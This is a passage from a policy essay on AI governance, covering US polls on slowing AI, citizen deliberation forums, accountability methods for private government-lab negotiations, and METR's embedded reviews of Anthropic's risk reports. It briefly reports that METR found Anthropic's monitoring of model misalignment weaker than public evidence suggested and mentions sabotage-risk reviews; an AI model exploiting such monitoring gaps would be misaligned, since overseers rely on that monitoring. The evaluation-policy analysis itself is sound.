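Polls are therefore the main evidence of public opinion on the pace of AI. Ipsos surveyed 1,277 American adults online for Reuters over four days ending on 20 September, eight days after Amodei's essay. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reported that 73% worried that AI companies had not gone far enough to prevent serious harm. Some 55% said slowing AI development would be a good thing and 13% a bad thing, which leaves almost a third who were unsure or did not answer. Asked to choose, 73% thought safe and responsible development mattered more than staying ahead of other countries, and 23% thought the opposite.

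Reuters and Ipsos surveyed registered voters in early October. According to CNA's *Most US voters say Trump, Congress don't take AI risks seriously*, 57% thought the Trump administration was not taking the risks of AI seriously enough, 54% said the same about Congress, and 84% saw AI as a threat to American workers.

Support for regulation depends heavily on the question:

- In March, 61% of Republicans and 56% of Democrats favoured regulating AI, according to Axios' *Vanderbilt poll finds bipartisan support for AI regulations* (2026).
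- Earlier in the year, 65% had said the government had done too little to regulate it (Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact*).
- In August, 59% wanted strict regulation because of the risks, and 25% wanted minimal regulation to promote innovation (Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge*).
- In July, 89% wanted independent reviews of the most powerful systems before their release (Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026)).

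People evidently find a specific safeguard easier to support than "regulation". The partisan pattern is less stable. Republicans were slightly more favourable in March, but in the October survey 80% of Democrats and 61% of Republicans supported stricter regulation. The two surveys used different questions and samples, and much happened between them, so the figures do not prove that Democrats changed their minds.

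Verasight also asked about rules drafted by the industry. About 43% of respondents said such rules are mainly designed to benefit the companies, and 9% said they mainly protect the public. This suggests that the public may also distrust private talks between officials and labs, although the answers may reflect the companies' reputation as much as how they make rules.

Polls measure worry about AI well, but they are a poor way to choose a policy. A person who tells Ipsos that a slowdown would be good has not said how long it should last, who should enforce it, or whether it should go ahead if Chinese labs refuse to join. In *Toward Representative AI Governance*, Rose (2026) concluded from earlier polls that most people want action but few agree on what to do first or who should do it.

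A poll also can't show whether people would keep their opinion after hearing the best arguments against it. In Meta's forums, participants turned against some intrusive uses of AI but became more positive about AI in general. Support for a slowdown could rise or fall if people spent a weekend studying it.

### Four common objections

Recruitment and analysis take most of the time in public deliberation, which critics often call too slow for a technology that changes every few months. Meta's 2023 forum took one weekend, but the lab did not publish its full analysis until the following April, and its main report on the November 2025 glasses forum came out in June 2026. An organiser in a hurry could probably shorten both recruitment and analysis. The White House and six companies took nine weeks to put dates on their September 2026 accord, which would have left time for a weekend forum.

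Meeting in person is slower and more expensive. France's Citizens' Convention on Climate, which brought 150 people together over about nine months in 2019 and 2020, cost more than €5 million. In *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, Landemore proposes starting with an online consultation run by AI models, because she thinks nothing else is fast enough. Online discussions among people would then improve the first draft, and citizens' assemblies could later replace it.

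As an example of how quickly AI can gather public views, Landemore cites Anthropic's use of an AI interviewer in 2025 to question nearly 81,000 Claude users in a week. But those users talked only to the AI, so they couldn't hear one another's objections. Landemore also warns that the models that summarise people's answers have their own values, which are often more secular or individualist than most people's. A lab that used its own model to summarise the public's views of AI would have a conflict of interest.

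Participants lack expertise, but they can learn some of what they need. The share of Americans who agreed that chatbots repeat biases in their training data, which is true, rose from 57% to 69% during the 2023 forum. Among Brazilians, it rose only from 48% to 51%, so the briefing did not work equally well everywhere. In the glasses forum, the share with no opinion on constant recording fell from 13% to 4%. This learning equips people to say whether they would accept a stranger's glasses recording them, though it would not equip them to set the threshold for a biological weapons test. Engineers have no special authority on whether people should accept being recorded.

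The objection about sponsors is more serious. Meta chose the four countries for its 2023 forum, all of which have many Meta users. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Industry-Wide Deliberative Forum Invites Public to Weigh In*, which announced the forum for six companies, promised better "product market fit" as well as more trust. Companies are entitled to ask customers what they want, but that is different from asking citizens what companies should be allowed to do.

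Participants also tended to like AI more by the end. In all ten national samples from Meta's forums between 2023 and 2025, the share who saw AI as good for their own lives rose over the course of the event, with increases ranging from 1 point in South Africa to 12 in Turkey. People may simply have learned about useful features, and they were willing to reject intrusive ones. Still, a company that sells AI has a reason to pay for an event with this effect. The forums did not stop the general decline in enthusiasm. The share of Americans with a positive view after deliberating fell from 54% in 2023 to 47% in 2025.

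The best-supported objection to public deliberation is that companies and officials can ignore the results. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project gathered principles for an AI model from about 1,000 Americans. Anthropic trained a model on them and found that it was less biased in some areas than one trained on the company's own principles. Yet a small internal team, advised by a few outside experts, wrote the new constitution that Anthropic published in January 2026 to set out how its model Claude should behave.

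In 2023, OpenAI paid ten teams to develop ways of gathering public input. Landemore, who advised the programme, writes that it never came close to the scale OpenAI's reach could support. She counts Anthropic's trial as proof that public input can improve a model. That seems right, and it makes Anthropic's decision not to use the method again harder to explain as a technical failure.

Alice Siu, the Stanford lab's associate director, has organised forums with Meta, but wrote in *Let the Public Govern AI* (2025) that companies' "voluntary experiments aren't enough" and called on policymakers to create incentives for deliberation.

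### Does the public raise what companies avoid?

Amba Kak predicted in 2023 that wider public deliberation would raise issues that companies would not address voluntarily. The Action Plan consultation mostly supports her, because advocacy groups wrote about civil rights and ethics while frontier developers tended to avoid them. Organisations also made 605 recommendations on gathering evidence of AI's risks, such as through incident reporting and tests by outside auditors, and the developers avoided this subject too. But companies may later accept measures they once avoided, as leading companies did when they agreed to outside auditors in September 2026, after a summer of serious incidents.

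Copyright fits her prediction less well because companies had not avoided the subject. OpenAI had asked the government to protect its freedom to train models on copyrighted works. The individuals who wrote in wanted the opposite, so the public contributed a different demand rather than a new topic. Officials meeting privately with AI companies might have heard only one side.

Company forums are a harder test of public deliberation because the sponsor sets the questions. Meta gave participants three proposals about when AI glasses should record. All three concerned the wearer's control, and none would have required consent from the people in view. Participants brought those people up anyway, and one worried that constant recording would "disrespect" others who might not want it. Participants also raised the danger that wearers would lose the habit of thinking for themselves.

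People add their own concerns even when a company has written the agenda, but these concerns mostly relate to the assigned subject. A group discussing smart glasses is unlikely to take up competition policy, one of the subjects Kak found missing in 2023. The Swiss participants had more freedom because they defined their own issues, and they raised the speed of AI development without being asked about it.

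## Can private talks be made answerable to the public?

Officials who bargain in private can still take public instructions beforehand and answer for the result afterwards. American trade negotiators have worked roughly this way since the 1970s, and some of their methods would suit talks about AI.

| Method | Defect it repairs | Main cost | Where governments have tried it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public mandate before talks begin | Officials can drop a subject without anyone noticing | Some delay, and companies learn what officials want | US trade talks |
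| Outside advisers sworn to secrecy | Affected groups have nobody in the room | Vetting takes time, and advisers can't consult their own members | US trade talks |
| Published text and reasons, with a confidential annex | Outsiders can't judge the terms | Little, unless the parties fight over what belongs in the annex | US intelligence budgets |
| Delayed release of records | Nobody learns what officials conceded | Some candour | The Federal Reserve |
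| Expiry date | A stopgap becomes permanent | The parties have to negotiate again | US surveillance law |
| Vote by a legislature | The deal lacks legal force and public consent | Weeks or months, and the deal may fail | Treaties and trade agreements |

### Instructions before the talks, advisers during them

A law in force from 2015 to 2021 set out Congress's aims for trade agreements and required the president to give 90 days' notice before opening talks. The public could read the finished text at least 60 days before he signed it. A mandate for AI talks might require labs to report serious incidents and let outside evaluators publish their findings. Critics could then compare the result with the instructions, which they could not do in 2023.

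A mandate should probably state aims and leave out fallback positions. If officials announce that they would settle for a three-month delay, the labs have no reason to offer four. But a secret mandate causes trouble too. The EU's governments kept their mandate for a trade deal with the United States secret for about sixteen months. They published it in October 2014, after copies had leaked and opposition had grown, and the talks eventually ended without a deal.

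Advisers can watch how officials use a mandate. The US trade system has advisory committees, including one for labor and one for the environment, whose members hold security clearances and may read confidential proposals. The labor committee later publicly told Congress that it opposed the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement among twelve countries. But its members could not tell ordinary union members what was in the drafts while there was still time to change them. The system also favors business. In 2014, The Washington Post found that about 85% of the advisers came from companies or trade groups.

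An AI version would need a fixed share of seats for people outside the industry, chosen by someone other than the companies. Morar and Trivedi complained that the 2023 commitments left companies to decide when to consult civil society. They wanted academics and advocates to help write the standards behind the commitments. They conceded that this might take longer, but expected it to produce more credible standards that legislators could later use.

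### What to publish, and when

Publishing the final text is the easiest improvement, as the September 2026 accord showed. Publishing the reasons behind it takes a little more work. A useful statement of reasons would name the strongest proposal the negotiators rejected and explain why, since readers can't learn that from the text.

Some material belongs in a confidential annex. Congress's intelligence bills, for example, have a public text and a classified annex that members can read. Officials could abuse this arrangement by moving whatever embarrasses them into the annex. An outsider who has read both can limit this by telling the public whether the annex contains anything that would change a reader's mind.

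METR, a research group that evaluates frontier models, has tried this with company reports. For its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), it saw Anthropic's report with and without redactions and judged the redactions justified on balance. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, went further and stated that no redacted information had been important to METR's conclusions, except where the report noted it. A one-sentence statement like this gives an attacker no useful information.

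Records of the talks themselves could be published later. The Federal Reserve waits five years to publish such records, but its newer members still asked fewer questions once they expected publication. After five years, the AI models under discussion will be obsolete and most of the officials will have left. A delay of one or two years would let voters judge people still in office, though companies would worry more about lawsuits.

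An expiry date forces officials to defend a deal again if they want to keep it. In June 2015, the legal authority behind the National Security Agency's bulk collection of Americans' phone records lapsed. Congress restored it the next day, but only with a ban on bulk collection. The 2023 commitments had no expiry date, so nobody has had to renew them.

An expiry date can weaken a pacing agreement, though. In the earlier two-lab example, rivals without an outside penalty kept their word only because cheating would start a race in later rounds. If both labs know which round is last, they race in it because there are no later rounds to protect. Each can foresee this, so neither has a reason to hold back in the round before, or in any earlier round. Real executives don't reason this strictly, but they would surely prepare to race as the date approached. A large enough legal penalty on a lab that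 races alone solves the problem, because it makes cheating a poor choice even in the last round. So Congress should decide on renewal well before the penalty lapses.

### How a vote strengthens a negotiator

Putnam (1988), in *Diplomacy and domestic politics*, explained why a negotiator who needs a legislature's approval can be in a stronger position than one who can sign alone. He described international negotiation as a two-level game, in which leaders bargain with one another at one table and with their own supporters, legislators and interest groups at another, and any deal has to succeed at both. He called the set of deals that a negotiator's own side would approve its "win-set". Agreement is possible only where the two sides' win-sets overlap.

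Suppose officials and labs are negotiating how long to delay training more capable models. The labs' boards would accept any delay up to six months.

| Shortest delay Congress would approve | Possible deals | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 2 to 6 months | A deal is easy, but the labs can push for 2 |
| 5 months | 5 to 6 months | Officials can truthfully refuse 4 |
| 7 months | None | The talks fail |

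A demanding Congress therefore helps the officials until it asks for more than the labs can accept. In Putnam's example, the US secretary of state repeatedly warned the Panamanians that a new Panama Canal treaty would need the votes of at least 67 senators, and President Jimmy Carter told Panama's leader that further American concessions would endanger approval. The Senate approved each of the two treaties in 1978 with 68 votes. A lab's chief executive can use the same tactic by saying that the board would never agree.

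Putnam also distinguished two ways of breaking a promise. In voluntary defection, a party cheats because it gains by doing so, as in the prisoner's dilemma. Involuntary defection happens when a negotiator means to keep a promise but the people at home refuse to approve it. US negotiators once agreed in trade talks to abolish the American Selling Price, a method of valuing imports, but Congress refused. An official who promised the labs protection from competition law could also break that promise involuntarily, because only Congress can reliably grant such protection.

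Needing approval can even help leaders do what they already want. At the 1978 Bonn summit, the West German chancellor, Helmut Schmidt, agreed to a fiscal stimulus that he had publicly resisted but privately favoured. According to Putnam, he "let himself be pushed". A chief executive who wanted to slow AI development could likewise tell investors that Congress had insisted.

Some deals fail at ratification. The United States signed the Trans-Pacific Partnership in February 2016 after more than five years of talks, but Congress never voted on it and Trump withdrew the following January. Publicity alone can also end a deal. Putnam notes that an American deal with Iran to trade arms for hostages collapsed as soon as the public heard of it. Many people would call that collapse a success, so a high failure rate isn't always a reason to oppose ratification.

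Leaders can also avoid the test. *The ratification premium*, an article on domestic politics and foreign policy, notes that democratic leaders avoid such constraints by striking bargains with other elites or by shaping policy to make it harder for voters to hold them accountable. In AI, the easiest way to avoid them is to call a deal voluntary, because then nobody has to vote on it. The White House called AI deals voluntary in 2023 and twice in 2026.

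### What METR saw inside Anthropic

None of these methods lets the public check whether a lab is telling the truth about its models. To address this, Amodei proposed embedding outside evaluators in the labs. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) argues that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, since some of it would help malicious actors or competitors. Evaluators would see that material and publish their reasoned conclusions.

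METR's October 2026 review is the best evidence so far that private talks can be made answerable to the public. Anthropic had published a redacted report on its models' risks and kept a fuller version private. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the fuller version for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, mainly because the models were not capable enough. But examples missing from the public version led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Readers of the public report alone would have trusted the monitoring too much, and METR could correct them without publishing the examples.

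The review also had serious limits. Jurkovic and colleagues relied entirely on a document that Anthropic had written, and the company could veto publication or redact any passage. It did neither, and METR made only minor changes after hearing its comments. Still, the public had no right to see the findings and depended on Anthropic not to block them. The company would have been most tempted to use its veto if the findings had been especially important.

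A second review came on 5 November, after Anthropic had supplied METR with internal data over about eleven weeks and let it interview staff. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but found it plausible that the July models had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. It also concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", as quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. In both reviews, the private evidence was less favorable to Anthropic than the public evidence. That is suggestive, though both reviews concern the same company report.

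This time Anthropic's redactions kept METR from publishing its more detailed estimates. Sam McCandlish, one of the company's founders, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder for others to check. He defended them by saying that details of what was speeding up research would give others "a roadmap" to go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). The argument is fair, but it is also convenient for a company about to sell shares. Outsiders now know that the public report erred and in which direction, but they have to take the size of the error largely on trust.

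The terms have improved since the October review. Six METR employees now have office space, company hardware and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Customer data, legally privileged information and the design of the models remain off limits. Anthropic can no longer veto METR's findings, but it can require narrowly defined redactions. METR can object to these in public without revealing the redacted content. Other evaluators have weaker rights. SecureBio, a nonprofit reviewing the report's chapter on chemical and biological weapons, needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

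### Who chooses, pays and dismisses the evaluators?

| | Who chose it? | Who pays? | Who can remove it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic | Donors, though labs supply free use of their models | Anthropic |
| Accenture at Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic | Presumably Anthropic |
| Federal examiners in national banks | The government | The banks, through compulsory fees | The government |

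Amodei compared embedded evaluators to bank supervisors, but a bank can't choose or dismiss its supervisors. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges (2026) argued that METR is not, because it has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic couldn't revoke. METR had disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. An accountant with ties that close might have to give up an audit.

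METR has nonetheless criticised its host, Anthropic. In May 2026 it wrote that an earlier Anthropic report on automated research did not "adequately support its conclusion" (METR, 2026). METR is funded by donations and takes no payment from the labs, which makes such criticism easier, but it could do little of this work without the access they give it.

Accenture, a large consulting firm, has more obvious conflicts. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, notes that Accenture already runs the largest deployment of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Anthropic will pay Accenture directly, and each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. In October Anthropic wrote that evaluators should not depend financially or operationally on the company they evaluate, which is hard to reconcile with its choice of Accenture in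 September. Anthropic admitted that pooled or government money would be better, and it acknowledges in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that no standards exist for what such evaluators may see or how they should report it.

There is good evidence that how auditors are paid affects what they report. Esther Duflo and three other economists ran an experiment with polluting factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, where each factory normally hired its own environmental auditor. For a random half of the factories, the economists assigned auditors by lot, paid them from a common fund, and had other inspectors recheck some of their readings. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report an illegal reading as legal, and their factories then polluted less. AI evaluations are much harder to recheck than pollution readings, but labs could copy the lottery and the common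 fund fairly easily. A rule that a lab may dismiss an evaluator only for published reasons would also help.

Even an ideal evaluator provides only part of what Bovens means by accountability. METR can ask questions and pass judgement, but someone else has to impose consequences. When METR found that a warning threshold might have been crossed, no outside body was required to decide how Anthropic should respond.

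### A pacing agreement in 90 days

Private negotiation and public deliberation can be combined. In the invented timetable below, Congress wants every American frontier lab to hold back, for up to six months, any model that fails a common safety test. Congress has already passed a law guaranteeing a vote by day 90.

| Stage | Days | What happens | What could fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public mandate | 1–15 | Congress holds hearings and publishes its aims; organisers start recruiting a mini-public | The aims are so vague that any deal would meet them |
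| Private bargaining | 16–45 | Officials, labs and cleared advisers negotiate; evaluators check the labs' technical claims | One lab walks out, or the parties hide a disagreement behind soft wording |
| Publication | 46–50 | Officials release the text and reasons, with a confidential annex | The annex swallows the test's consequences as well as its contents |
| Comment | 51–70 | Anyone may write in; the mini-public meets for a weekend; officials answer the main objections | Lobbyists flood the process, or officials ignore it |
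| Vote | 71–90 | Negotiators agree any last changes, then Congress votes yes or no | Congress rejects the deal, or the labs reject a change |

Congress would have to vote on the whole text without amendments, because any change would need the labs' consent and reopen the bargaining. This gives the negotiators some power over legislators, who may prefer a poor deal to none. Partly for that reason, the comment stage comes before the vote, while the text can still change.

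Thirty days for bargaining is optimistic, given how long the labs' talks on a standards body have taken. Even if each of the five stages had a 90% chance of finishing on time, independently of the others, all five would finish on time only about 59% of the time. A deadline works better when missing it has a consequence, so officials could publish their own draft on day 46 if the labs had not agreed.

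In an emergency, such as AI agents attacking hospitals, officials may have only days to act and would not want to wait for a weekend forum. They could use existing powers to order a halt for, say, 14 days, and publish the order and its legal basis within 48 hours. The order would lapse unless Congress extended it, while the 90-day process went ahead. The War Powers Resolution of 1973 works somewhat like this. It requires presidents to report military action to Congress within 48 hours and generally to end it after 60 days without approval. Presidents have often disputed or stretched that limit, so an AI version should specify that companies need not obey an expired order.

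### Respectability and delay

Critics of industry can object that all this makes a company's deal look like the public's deal. SE Gyges thought that presenting METR as a real check looked suspiciously like an attempt to evade oversight. A union adviser who loses every argument in private still appears on the list of participants. The critics who attended Senator Schumer's forums had much the same experience.

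The objection is weakest against a vote, because legislators can stop a bad deal. It is much stronger against advisers and evaluators whom the companies picked and who have no power over the outcome. They can still be useful, as METR was in October, but a lab shouldn't be able to cite their presence as consent.

Defenders of private talks worry instead that these steps bring back the delay and posturing that privacy was supposed to prevent. Labs release new models every few months, and 90 days is much longer than the 17 days between Amodei's first essay and the White House accord. But the accord had no deadlines until 82 days after the essay, so the private talks saved about a week.

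The more serious version of this worry is that Congress may not pass the law, given its record on AI legislation. The published text could still serve as voluntary promises on testing and reporting. The slowdown would be harder to sustain, because without a law the labs would again be agreeing among themselves to hold back their products, and subscribers would be ready to sue.
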